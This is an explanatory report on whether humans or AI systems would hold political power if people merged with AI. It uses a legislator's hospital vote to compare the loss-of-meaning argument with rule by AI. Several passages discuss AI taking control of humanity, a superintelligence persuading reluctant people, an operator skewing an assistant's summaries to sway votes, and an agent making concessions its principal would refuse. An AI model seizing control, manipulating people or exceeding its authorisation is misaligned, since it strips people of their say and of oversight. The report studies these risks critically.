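# Who holds political power if people merge with AI systems

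## What merging with AI and holding political power mean

Merging with AI is the idea that people and AI systems will become so closely connected that they think and act together, perhaps as one being. Silicon Valley calls this "the Merge", which Vance, in *The Merge*, describes as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. So far, people have made the laws and taxes that bind everybody in a country. If AI systems come to do much of the thinking behind such decisions, that raises the question of whether people still govern or the AI systems do. Some people who expect a merger reply that by then the question will no longer make sense.

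People use the word "merge" loosely. Vance writes of Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, as someone with AI "fused right into his brain". By the same account, the implant reads electrical signals from his motor cortex so that he can move a cursor, which is far from sharing a mind with a computer. "Coupling" is a more useful word for the whole range of lasting two-way connections in which a person and an AI system shape each other's decisions. Coupling comes in degrees, and "merger" can keep its narrow meaning of coupling so close that, on some accounts, the person and the AI system form one thinking being.

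### One legislator, four degrees of coupling

Suppose a fairly elected member of a national parliament must vote next week on a bill that would close small rural hospitals and enlarge those in cities. The bill is four hundred pages long. How she works through it and decides her vote depends on how closely she and an AI system are coupled.

At the loosest degree of merging, she uses AI as an assistant. She asks a chatbot what the bill would do to her district and has it draft a speech, then reads the answers and decides for herself how to vote. This is ordinary practice in 2026. Both chambers of the US Congress allow members and staff to use chatbots for official work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), and the House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, about half of which are now in use. Senator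 Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives across Alabama. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, uses AI for research, constituent email, speeches and bills. Some Kansas legislators told KMUW (2026) that they had used a chatbot to summarise a bill before a hearing or vote. It is harder to say how common this is among legislators in general. Most respondents to a March survey of the Ohio legislature use AI in their work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026), but only 40 of the 132 members responded.

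Drafting has changed quickly too. McQue recalls in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that it was an oddity when Congressman Ted Lieu had ChatGPT write a resolution in 2023. According to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, congressional staff and outside groups now draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT, and the House's own lawyers spend longer fixing these drafts than they would writing the bills from scratch.

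She is more closely coupled to an AI system when she authorises it to act in her name. It answers letters in her voice and negotiates amendments with other offices, and she learns what it did afterwards. If it also states her political preferences or casts her vote, it is an AI delegate. Parts of this arrangement already exist. One congressional aide told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that Claude runs the office's communications budget and that he hardly touches the spreadsheet any more. Another staffer has been exploring whether an AI system given his boss's past statements could write like his boss. The Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers, and its report describes no office in which software votes. Under House guidance, staff may not let AI finalise legislation. But the guidance may not be much of a barrier, because most staffers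 said they did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which the House or Senate had enforced them.

A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, or writes signals to it, and links it to a computer. A legislator with one would no longer need a keyboard, but existing devices serve patients, not healthy people who want to get through bills faster. Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, has had his implant since January 2024. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a patient with the nerve disease ALS has spoken through an implant every day for two years without researchers present. China's regulator has approved one implanted interface, made by the company Neuracle, according to *成立半年融资近6亿元，超声脑机接口能否“弯道超车”* (Qian, 2026). Arbaugh's implant carries signals only from his brain to the computer.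 He moves the cursor by thinking and sees the result on a screen like everybody else. Interfaces that both read the brain and alter its activity are less advanced, and those that use ultrasound "remain at the proof-of-concept stage", according to *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026).

The most extreme forms of merging, which nobody has built, would make her an uploaded mind or a joint mind. An upload would be a computer program that reproduces the workings of her brain closely enough to carry on her thinking. A joint mind would be her own brain connected so closely to an AI system that nobody, including her, could tell her thoughts about the hospitals from the system's.

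As of December 2026, people routinely use AI assistants and are gradually gaining the ability to authorise AI agents to act for them, but not to vote. Brain-computer interfaces are used in medicine, while joint minds that combine a person and an AI are still only forecast. Several companies are working on technology between these two stages.

### Merge Labs and the thought-reading headband

One of these companies, Merge Labs, took its name from the idea. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* divides its six founders into a business side and a scientific side. The business founders are Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, who know Altman through the identity-verification project World. The scientists are Mikhail Shapiro, a professor at Caltech, and Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, who earlier co-founded a non-profit that builds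 ultrasound brain interfaces. The company raised $252 million in its seed round from OpenAI, Bain Capital, Gabe Newell and others.

OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives Merge Labs' mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience" and describes Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". Altman leads OpenAI, which builds AI systems, and helped found a company that wants to connect brains to them. The founders' reasons for wanting this connection involve very capable AI. Blania thinks people will need such a device if that AI is to mean anything to them.

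The electrodes in today's implants pick up only nearby neurons, and the most aggressive designs go a few millimetres deep. Ultrasound reaches many centimetres into the brain and, according to Norman, still resolves detail down to a hundred microns. But it detects neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood volume, with a delay that Zhang puts at one to two seconds. Merge Labs wants to add proteins to neurons to turn each cell's activity into a signal that ultrasound can detect more faithfully. The device might at first sit on the membrane around the brain, and perhaps one day outside the head.

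Much of this does not exist yet. Merge Labs' founders will not say how the proteins would reach the neurons. Gene therapy is the likely route, but Core Memory notes that no current therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that a sufficient dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The company plans to start with medical trials and eventually offer a product to as many people as possible. Blania gives a timeline of "many years", while Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, relaying a report in Nature, gives one of decades. Butterfly Network (2026), which makes ultrasound chips, announced a partnership with Merge Labs in September 2026. Merge Labs' Chinese rival Gestala raised 570 million yuan within half a year of its founding. Gestala's first product is for chronic pain, and its chief executive told Qian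 that the company hopes for regulatory approval in the first half of 2028.

Naomi Bashkansky expects something much sooner. Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain signals into text without surgery, and published a forecast on 4 August, *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026). In the scene set in 2027, Bashkansky puts on a headband, looks over plots made by an AI agent, and finds the labels confusing. Every ten seconds, Conduit's model converts Bashkansky's thoughts into written instructions and, because "auto-send" is on, passes them to the agent, which gives each task to a subagent. When Bashkansky goes to make coffee and briefly thinks about a lunch the next day, the agent takes this as a cue to update a chart that might come up there.

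In the same forecast, by 2030 AI companies train their models to take in encoded brain signals directly, without text in between, and Conduit has begun work on writing to the brain. By 2035 the AI feels like "a sixth sense and another limb", which is the scene closest to the joint mind. Bashkansky calls the scenes "optimistic but highly plausible", but is a new employee describing the employer's product. Bashkansky reports that decoding improves steadily with more hours of training data, but places the technology in its "GPT-2 era", a reference to the 2019 language model that wrote fluent text but had little practical use.

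In both plans an AI system interprets the signals. OpenAI expects software that will "interpret intent" from limited and noisy data, and Conduit's model fills the gaps with what a person is likely to say. If the legislator wore such a headband, she might skim the hospital bill and feel uneasy about a clause on ambulances. The decoder could render her unease as an instruction, and an agent could then draft an amendment and send it to the committee. Ordinarily she would authorise an agent by handing it a task, but here her only act of authorisation would have been switching on auto-send, perhaps months earlier.

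### Power over people and power to do things

Whether the legislator has lost power in that scene depends on what power is. The philosopher Bales distinguishes two kinds in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024). Power over others is the extent to which a person can get them to do things they would not otherwise do. Power to do things is the extent to which a person can undertake a broad range of actions. The legislator has both, because her vote helps make laws that people must obey even if they dislike them, and her staff, budget and chatbot let her do more in a day than she could alone.

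When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other party loses something. Gaining power to do things need not make anyone lose. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients can do more as well. But it can leave others worse off when it depends on scarce resources, which Bales notes one party can take only by depriving another. Attention is one such resource in politics. In the Washington Post report that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, a press secretary in a congressional office with strict AI rules complained that other offices had an unfair advantage, since with more AI "we could churn out so many op-eds".

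Having power over others is not always wrong. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. We would not say that this coach disempowers the team. Bales calls illegitimate power over others "domination", and a person can dominate others without ever using that power. Bales stays mostly neutral about what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without responding to those interests.

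Human beings could lose power to AI systems in two further ways. Bales uses "incapacitation" to mean that people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, which includes finding food and shelter, forming relationships and doing things that matter to them. "Disenfranchisement" means that humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, since they might live comfortably but have no say in those decisions.

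In this report, political power means the ability to determine collectively binding decisions, whether or not one holds an office. It is a form of power over others, and losing it altogether would be a large part of disenfranchisement. The definition is harder to apply if an AI system shapes what people believe and want, and people then freely choose what suits the system. Bales does not count this as disenfranchisement, because people still make the decisions, but grants that it raises similar issues. This case arises routinely for legislators who learn what is in a bill from a chatbot.

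### Office, the right to rule and what actually happens

"Who rules?" can mean at least three things: who officially holds office and casts its votes, who has the right to make decisions that the people bound by them ought to accept, or who determines what happens. In a healthy democracy, these questions have roughly the same answer, so one word is usually enough for all three.

Political power and the right to hold it could belong to different people long before AI. Suppose a legislator wins an election, but a rival falsifies the count and takes her seat. The rival now holds the office and casts votes that make law, although only the legislator has the right to do so.

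Coupling to an AI system can separate holding office, and having the right to it, from determining decisions in a less visible way. A legislator might keep her seat but follow her AI assistant's recommendation on every technical bill for two years. She still holds the office and has a right to it, since the voters chose her. One way to find out who determines her vote on a hospital bill is to consider what would change it. She would have voted no if the assistant had recommended it, but a different first impression of her own would not have changed her vote. By this test, the recommendation determines her vote. Yet she could have refused it, so she still has power if power is an ability that one may leave unused. Both descriptions are accurate, and people who disagree about whether she governs may only be disagreeing about which to use. The disagreement becomes substantive if the assistant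 has shaped her picture of the bill so much that refusing would never occur to her.

The operator of an AI system, meaning the company, state or person able to change, update or switch it off, may have influence without holding office. Suppose an engineer adjusts the assistant so that its summaries dwell on the savings from hospital closures and barely mention the longer ambulance journeys, and votes change as a result. The engineer has influenced those votes without being elected. A mild version of such control already exists in Congress, where the Copilot that the House licensed refuses requests to criticise a party or politician. That restriction may well be sensible, but it limits what an elected member's office can do with the product.

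If she becomes part of a joint mind halfway through her term, the seat does not change hands and the clerk still records votes under her name, but the joint mind determines how those votes are cast. It is hard to say whether the joint mind has the right to rule, because the voters consented to a particular woman and it is unclear whether she is what now occupies the seat. A law that kept AI systems off the ballot would therefore settle who may hold office, but not who determines the votes or who has the right to rule.

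### Two views of who would rule

"We want to make sure we're using AI, and AI isn't using us," said Congressman Jamie Raskin, according to the Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Raskin assumes that people and AI systems are separate. The following sections compare two views that differ on whether they will remain separate.

According to the loss-of-meaning claim, there would be no point in asking whether humans or AI systems rule after a merger, because the two would no longer exist separately. It would also be pointless to ask whether an AI system could win an election, since every candidate would be partly AI.

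The other view is that people will come under separate rule, meaning government by AI systems that are distinct actors from the people they govern. People could deliberately give AI systems lasting, ultimate control, which is called a handover, or the systems could take control unasked. In either case, one could distinguish the rulers from the ruled and say which were human.

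## The argument that merger makes the question of who rules lose its meaning

Few of the people who predict merger set out the loss-of-meaning claim step by step. Most of them write blog posts or give interviews, and leave the reasoning to the audience. As an argument, the claim goes roughly like this:

1. To ask whether humans or AI systems rule is to ask which of two separate parties determines collectively binding decisions.
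2. After merger, everyone who takes part in those decisions will be both human and AI.
3. No boundary inside such a being will separate a human who decides from an AI system that decides.
4. So there will no longer be two separate parties.
5. A question that offers a choice between parties that do not exist separately has no answer worth seeking.
6. Therefore, after merger, the question "do humans or AI systems rule?" has no answer worth seeking.

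The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. It also has some everyday plausibility, because when a cake wins a baking prize, nobody asks whether the flour or the eggs won it.

But the conclusion only covers whether the rulers are human or AI. It leaves open which merged beings rule, how they came to rule and whether the others can remove them. Suppose every member of the legislator's parliament and every voter has merged with an AI system. A bare majority of members could still close the rural hospitals against the wishes of the people who use them. Those people would still want to know who had voted for the bill and when the next election was, even though everyone involved was part AI.

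### What the advocates of merger have said

The best-known advocates support the claim in different ways. Ray Kurzweil and Elon Musk expect people to become the AI. An essay on the website Edge describes people and machines as already being a single system. Sam Altman hopes that those who merge will care about one another's interests.

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who works at Google, predicted in a 2005 book that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he predicts that in the late 2030s robots the size of blood cells will enter the brain through its capillaries and wirelessly connect its top layer to digital neurons in the cloud. To people who worry about competing with AI for survival, he replies that AI is "not an alien invasion" and is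 "evolving from within us". This supports the premise that no boundary will separate the human from the AI. Kurzweil draws no conclusion from it about government, and he would need a further argument to do so, because where something comes from is a poor guide to who controls it. For example, armies come from the people of a country, and some have overthrown the governments that raised them.

Musk gave a fuller argument in 2017, in interviews for the blog Wait But Why. He said that people communicate with computers very slowly, for instance by moving two thumbs on a phone. If the connection stays that slow, he argued, AI will develop separately from us, and the more separate it is, the more likely it is to turn on us. A fast enough brain-computer interface would add a layer to the mind alongside the cortex and the limbic system, which handles emotions and urges. Musk said of this layer, "It's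 not some thing that you offload to, it's you." When the blog's writer objected that computers would still think much faster than people, Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but called it "directionally correct". But bandwidth measures how much information passes between two things, and a fast connection could carry the AI's preferences to the person as easily as the person's to the AI.

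Musk told Wait But Why that billions of "human-AI symbiotes", each a separate individual, would decide together what the future should be. On this account the question of who rules keeps its meaning, and the answer is people, with AI as part of them. Musk also had a political reason for wanting merger, which assumes that it matters who holds power. In a 2018 interview, which Axios' *Elon Musk* reports, he hoped merger would stop intelligence from being "monopolistically held in a purely digital form by governments and large corporations".

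He has since become less hopeful about control. In Patel's *Elon Musk*, a podcast interview from 2026, Musk predicted that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, and that humans would eventually account for less than one per cent of all intelligence. He thought it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control" over AI a million times larger than biological intelligence. Asked how the two populations should relate, he spoke of giving AI the right values, so that it would want humanity to continue. This is much closer to separate rule than to merger, because Musk treats humans and AI systems as distinct and says that humans will not be in charge.

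In his Edge essay *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular*, Chris Anderson, the curator of the TED conferences, argues that intelligence grows with every connection, so a society can be smarter than a person. He concludes that intelligent machines would draw on people instead of destroying them. The Marginalian's *What to Think About Machines That Think* (2015) quotes the essay's central passages. "Us versus the machines is the wrong mental model," Anderson writes, because people and machines are all becoming part of one "immense connected brain" in which people are the neurons. Of the advocates here, he comes closest to claiming that merger makes the question of who rules lose its meaning, since he rejects the contrast between humans and machines.

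Yet Anderson's own examples still involve two separate parties. He makes tea each morning and goes to his computer of his own free will, but then, he says, "I surrender much of my will to the machine", which implies that the machine is something other than him. He also imagines a hybrid superintelligence asking people to have children genetically edited for more creativity and less aggression. He grants that a few people may not appreciate the request, but suggests that a gorgeous 3D simulation of the future child might persuade them. Here the superintelligence wants something from reluctant people and has very good means of persuading them. Anderson expects the distinctive human contribution to fade, and adds that by then "we may not actually care". He may be right, but people can stop caring who rules them and still be ruled.

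Altman's argument relies on shared aims instead of the premise about boundaries. In his 2017 post *The Merge*, which has the same title as Vance's later piece, he starts from the idea that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and hopes for "one team" whose members care how the others fare. If humans and AI systems were such a team, the question of who rules might still have an answer, but the answer would matter less.

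However, a merge does not guarantee shared aims. Altman's examples of merging range from electrodes in the brain to becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", and a friend can have its own interests. Hudson (2017) objected within days that Altman was assuming "the machines will want to bring us with them". Even a team that agrees on its aims may disagree about how to reach them. Everyone in the legislator's parliament may want as many patients as possible to survive but disagree about whether a few large hospitals would save more lives than many small ones. Altman also describes the merge so far in terms that suggest an unequal relationship, writing that our phones "control us" and that search engines "decide what we think".

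Altman's later statements treat power as something that still needs distributing. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he says that "the merge happens slowly" and that some people will probably decide to "plug in", while many others live much as before. If so, the premise that everyone who takes part in decisions will be both human and AI is false, at least for a long time. He also wants superintelligence to be "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country", within broad limits that society decides on. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people" rather than entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasts this with the 2017 post and suggests that he was trying to calm people worried about layoffs. Whatever his motive, a tool is separate from the person who uses it, and there is usually no doubt that the person should be in charge.

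None of the four makes the full argument that merger would make the question of who rules meaningless. Kurzweil and Altman each supply a premise, Anderson rejects the contrast between humans and machines without discussing government, and Musk concluded in 2017 that people would rule together. People can also welcome merger without accepting the argument. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay from early 2024, encourages the people building merge technology, but its writer spends several pages on law and government. The writer asks what a subpoena or a warrant would look like when devices hold data about what goes on in someone's mind, and worries most about whether people will be able to opt out. The writer expects merger to make these questions about who may do what to whom more pressing.

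### From "each of us" to "all of us"

The hope that billions of merged people would rule together depends on a change in what "we" means. In "we will merge with AI," it means each person individually, while in "we will rule," it means the public as a group. Everyone could therefore merge with AI without the public ruling.

If everyone in a dictatorship merged with an AI system, including the dictator, the secret police and the prisoners, each of them could do more than before. The prisoners might plan better escapes, but the police would have better ways of catching them, and merging itself would not give anyone a vote. In Bales' terms, everyone would have gained power to do things, while power over others might be distributed exactly as it was. Mass literacy similarly made individuals far more capable, yet many dictators have ruled literate populations.

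Musk himself has slipped from "each" to "all". In September 2018 remarks to the podcaster Joe Rogan, collected by organism.earth, he described Google and everyone connected to it as "one giant cybernetic collective" and said that "we're all collectively programming the AI". Users as a group have almost no control over Google's systems, even though each query adds a little to what those systems learn. The company's management chooses how to rank results and what to do with users' data.

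In the same conversation Musk said that if billions of people merged, the outcome for humanity would be "the sum of human will". But there is more than one way to add up wills. Suppose a hundred people vote on the hospital bill. Sixty live in cities and mildly favour it, and forty live in the countryside and object strongly because their nearest emergency ward would close. If every person counts once, the bill passes by 60 to 40. If wills are weighted by strength, and each rural voter cares three times as much as each city voter, the objections weigh 120 against 60 and the bill fails. Someone has to choose the method, and whoever does has a good deal of political power.

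A more modest version of Musk's idea survives this. Wait But Why uses the analogy of Superman, arguing that if everyone has superpowers, it is harder for any one person to do harm on a massive scale. Spreading AI widely might well make people harder to dominate, provided that they get roughly equal shares and that the operators of their systems do not interfere with them. Merger ensures neither condition. But this is an argument for a balance of power, and merged people who cannot dominate one another still need some way to settle disputes, such as whether to close the hospitals.

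### What it would take to have no disputes

A defender of the loss-of-meaning claim can reply that all this assumes too weak a merger. If everyone became part of one fully merged mind, there would be nobody left to disagree with, and so no need for votes, offices or rulers.

I think this is the best reply available, but it asks for a great deal.

Joining each person to their own AI system would not make the question of who rules lose its meaning, since that leaves billions of separate minds, as in Musk's scheme. The legislator could form a joint mind with her assistant and still face several hundred colleagues who had done the same with theirs. People would have to join with one another and share what they want as well as what they know, because two people who have read the same four hundred pages can still disagree about how much a longer ambulance journey matters. The joint mind would also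 have to include everyone bound by its decisions, or it would rule over those outside it.

Hardly anyone who works on the technology seems to expect this. Wait But Why asked experts whether sharing thoughts would turn humanity into a hive mind, and almost all of them expected that people would instead think together when it suited them and otherwise become more individual.

Even within one mind, it can make sense to ask which part is in charge. Musk told Rogan that people may believe their thinking part is in charge, but that the limbic system mostly is, and the cortex works to keep it happy. If that makes sense for two parts of a brain, it makes just as much sense to ask whether the AI layer would be in charge of both. A defender of the merger argument could answer that nobody calls the limbic system a tyrant, because the whole person enjoys or suffers the results. That seems right for a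 mind that included everyone and had a single set of interests. There might still be a question about which part of that mind had the most influence, but it would belong more to psychology than to politics.

Before the merger, when it plainly matters who rules, separate people would still have to decide whether to create such a mind, who must join it and whether anyone may leave.

### What happens to the parts when living things merge

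In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in the journal PNAS whether humans and AI could become a new evolutionary individual. Bownds (2025) reproduces the opening of their article in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*. The opening describes past transitions in which autonomous units became components of a higher-level individual: genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into multicellular organisms, and solitary insects into colonies. Natural selection then acts on the wholes, which vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, with some leaving more descendants than others.

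The argument's main example is the complex cell, which began when two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, came to live together. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains that the result was unequal. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy, lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Although the two have merged thoroughly, a biologist can still say which regulates the other, so merging did not make the question of control meaningless.

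According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg suggest that humans might provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the informational hub. People would then be in the position of the mitochondria. Rainey warns that the lineage which starts a transition need not end up in command, and that AI's human origin "would confer no protection". This warning directly counters Kurzweil's reassurance that AI comes from within us.

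For selection to act on humans and AI together, the combination has to reproduce. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposed that this could be done simply by copying the algorithms from parents' AI devices to their children's. Rainey's 2026 article adds that a company could encode its routines, knowledge and ways of deciding in an AI system, then copy that system to new places, where it would recruit new staff. Companies that copied themselves most reliably would spread, and they would probably select and keep people who complied with the system's routines. Similarly, when the legislator retires, her party might pass her AI system to the next candidate, chosen partly for working well with it. After five or six elections, the system would have been in use much longer than any of the legislators had held the seat.

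Hochberg says that such a transition would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many past transitions involved a loss of autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. That stability would be little comfort to people who wanted a say in decisions, however. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that he and Rainey also want people to steer the process to preserve human agency. This is hard to reconcile with Rainey's observation that the parts lost autonomy in every known transition. People who want to keep their agency may have to stop short of a full transition, or be the first to go through one without losing autonomy.

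People might avoid this outcome because, unlike microbes, they may be able to foresee it and pass laws against it. Rainey calls the analysis of humans and AI speculative, and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that he sets out conditions for a transition without predicting one. The analogy with microbes is a weak guide to what will happen to people, but it is much stronger as a counterexample. A single case of merged parts with unequal control is enough to show that merger does not by itself remove the difference between controlling and being controlled.

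Nor would an evolutionary merger have to produce the joint mind that the loss-of-meaning claim needs. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that many biological collectives are evolutionary individuals without being cognitive ones. Shi distinguishes five levels of integration between people and AI:

- In instrumental use, a person could stop using the AI without reorganising how they think.
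- In cognitive scaffolding, which is common today, the AI organises or retrieves information while the person keeps the goals and does the evaluating.
- In recurrent coupling, which is emerging, each regularly shapes what the other does next.
- In partial informational integration, which is possible with AI agents, shared records make the future states of both depend on their history together.
- In constitutive integration, person and AI jointly maintain and revise the same representations of events, and use them across many kinds of thinking.

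Shi lists the last of these as "not established", so people could become parts of a larger evolutionary individual while keeping their separate minds and all their disagreements.

### Political symbiosis between two partners

Musk's word for merged people, "symbiotes", comes from biology, where symbiosis usually means two different organisms living closely together. Furlanis and Cerovac (2025), in *Human-AI Political Symbiosis*, use the word in this older sense. They worry that misinformation, deepfakes and too much reliance on AI summaries are making citizens worse at judging political questions. They doubt that education, self-regulation by companies and government rules will be enough, and propose using more AI, designed to strengthen people's own judgement.

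In the weak form of this symbiosis, AI is a useful tool for particular democratic goals. The legislator might use it to check whether a thousand near-identical letters about the hospital bill came from real constituents. In the strong form, people and AI depend on each other for democracy to survive and flourish. She and her voters might then need AI to tell real letters, speeches and videos from fake ones.

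Furlanis and Cerovac describe both forms as cooperation between two partners, and they want to keep liberal democracy, in which ultimate authority rests with the citizens. In their account, the question of who rules therefore keeps its meaning, because citizens rule and AI helps them do it well. It is harder to say that citizens rule in the strong form. A nucleus and a mitochondrion also depend on each other, yet one still regulates the other. If citizens could no longer judge a bill or a candidate without AI, they would formally keep their authority, but how much of it they could use would depend on the AI.

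## Philosophical arguments on when a person and an AI system are one agent

The loss-of-meaning claim holds only if a merged being has no boundary between a human who decides and an AI system that decides. Some philosophers argue that minds already extend into the things people use. If so, that boundary would be hard to draw even without implants. Older puzzles about whether a person survives when her parts change are also relevant, as is more recent work on how several agents can form one. An agent here is anything that has goals and acts on them as a unit, such as a person, an organisation or an AI system.

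### Otto's notebook

In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If they are right, some of Otto's beliefs are partly outside his head.

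The example relies on the general principle that a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would readily call it thinking if it happened inside the head. Clark and Chalmers mention Tetris players, who can turn a falling block on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, but need about 1,000 to turn it in their heads. Players often turn the block on the screen to find out whether it fits, so pressing the button is part of how they work it out.

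Not everything a person uses becomes part of her mind. Four features make Otto's notebook a good candidate:

1. He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers regard the first three as crucial and the fourth as debatable, since people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. The speed of the connection matters much less. They imagine that Inga's friend Lucy has an unusually slow link between her memory and the rest of her brain, and say that she still believes what she can easily recall. This counts against Musk's hope that more bandwidth would make AI part of us. By the notebook standard, a phone could extend a legislator's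 mind as much as an implant could.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from Otto's beliefs to Otto himself. They say he is "best regarded as an extended system", made up of a living body and outside resources. Interfering with his notebook might then be as morally serious as interfering with his person.

### The pencil and the mathematician

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of inferring that a thing is part of a thinker from the fact that it is coupled to the thinker. Their opening joke illustrates the error: a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. The nerve cells that lead into a muscle, for example, are coupled to it but are not part of it. If being always at hand, often used and implicitly trusted were enough to make something part of someone's memory, a rock could qualify.

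Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that his view doesn't require the pencil to think anything. No single neuron thinks that two and two make four, but neurons are still parts of something that does. His reply doesn't explain what makes one thing a part and another a mere accessory, which is what Adams and Aizawa wanted to know.

Adams and Aizawa argue that thinking has to involve content that does not come from convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would, but a thought about a tree is about a tree without any such agreement. The ink marks in Otto's notebook get their meaning from convention, so by this standard they are not part of his thinking. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, and they present their answer as the one that best fits the evidence so far.

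Some of Adams and Aizawa's evidence that brains process information differently from machines is out of date. They point out that brains can handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions, while phones, cameras and DVD players cannot, but machines can now do both. Machines may still do them differently from brains, but the gap in ability is no longer evidence of that. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models satisfy key requirements of several philosophical theories of representation. If so, an AI system's internal states might have content of their own, which would bring them much closer to counting as thinking by Adams and Aizawa's standard.

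This would not help show that the AI system is part of the legislator, however. The contents of Otto's notebook seem to be his beliefs partly because there is nobody else who could hold them. An AI system that thinks for itself could hold the beliefs instead, so the stronger the case that it thinks, the more it looks like a second party.

In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they add that thinking is spread across a coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means. Suppose the legislator's AI assistant tells her that ambulances will take 20 minutes to reach the nearest remaining hospital, and she repeats this in a speech, but the true figure is 50. She and the assistant are behaving like one thinker if she treats the mistake as hers and they revise everything that rested on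 it, but like two if she blames the assistant.

### Why an AI system makes a poor notebook

*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes Digital Andy, a chatbot the three built by giving a GPT model access to a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications. When a user asks a question, an app finds relevant passages and passes them to the model. The store closely resembles Otto's notebook, but Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended AI system. One problem is that the app does the looking up and the model only receives the results, whereas Otto opens his notebook himself. A person can end up in the model's position, as the legislator would if her system decided when to brief her on the hospital bill and what to include.

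Unlike a notebook, an AI agent can pursue goals. If a legislator tells one to get an amendment on ambulances adopted, it may plan several steps ahead and offer another office a concession that she would have refused to make. An AI system also adds ideas of its own when it helps her write a speech. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "midtended" for work that falls somewhere between what a person intends and what an outside process contributes. If she begins a sentence and accepts the system's ending, the finished sentence is more definite than anything she had yet meant to say.

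Otto's notebook is also his alone, whereas a popular model serves millions of people at once, many of whom want opposite things. If the model were part of the mind of everyone who relied on it, the legislator and the minister who wrote the bill would share part of their minds while arguing about the hospitals. That is not contradictory, but it is unlike ordinary memory, because one change to the model could shift what both of them believe, whereas changing the minister's memories doesn't change the legislator's.

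The operator can make such a change without asking either of them. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users, according to *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026). Clark and Chalmers considered a milder worry, that someone might tamper with Otto's notebook. They answered that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain, and that this mere possibility does not stop her from having beliefs. Their answer seems right for rare accidents and crimes, but it is less convincing if the notebook's manufacturer can rewrite any page overnight and does so every few months as part of normal business.

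Whether Otto would believe the rewritten pages depends on whether belief requires the fourth condition, past endorsement, which Clark and Chalmers leave open. If it does, new text he never endorsed is not yet his belief; otherwise, whatever the operator installs becomes his belief as long as he would accept it automatically. An operator could then change an elected legislator's mind about rural hospitals without giving her a reason. If the extended mind thesis is true of her, updating her AI system is more like brain surgery than like revising a reference book, and who controls the system matters even more than it would if the system were only a tool.

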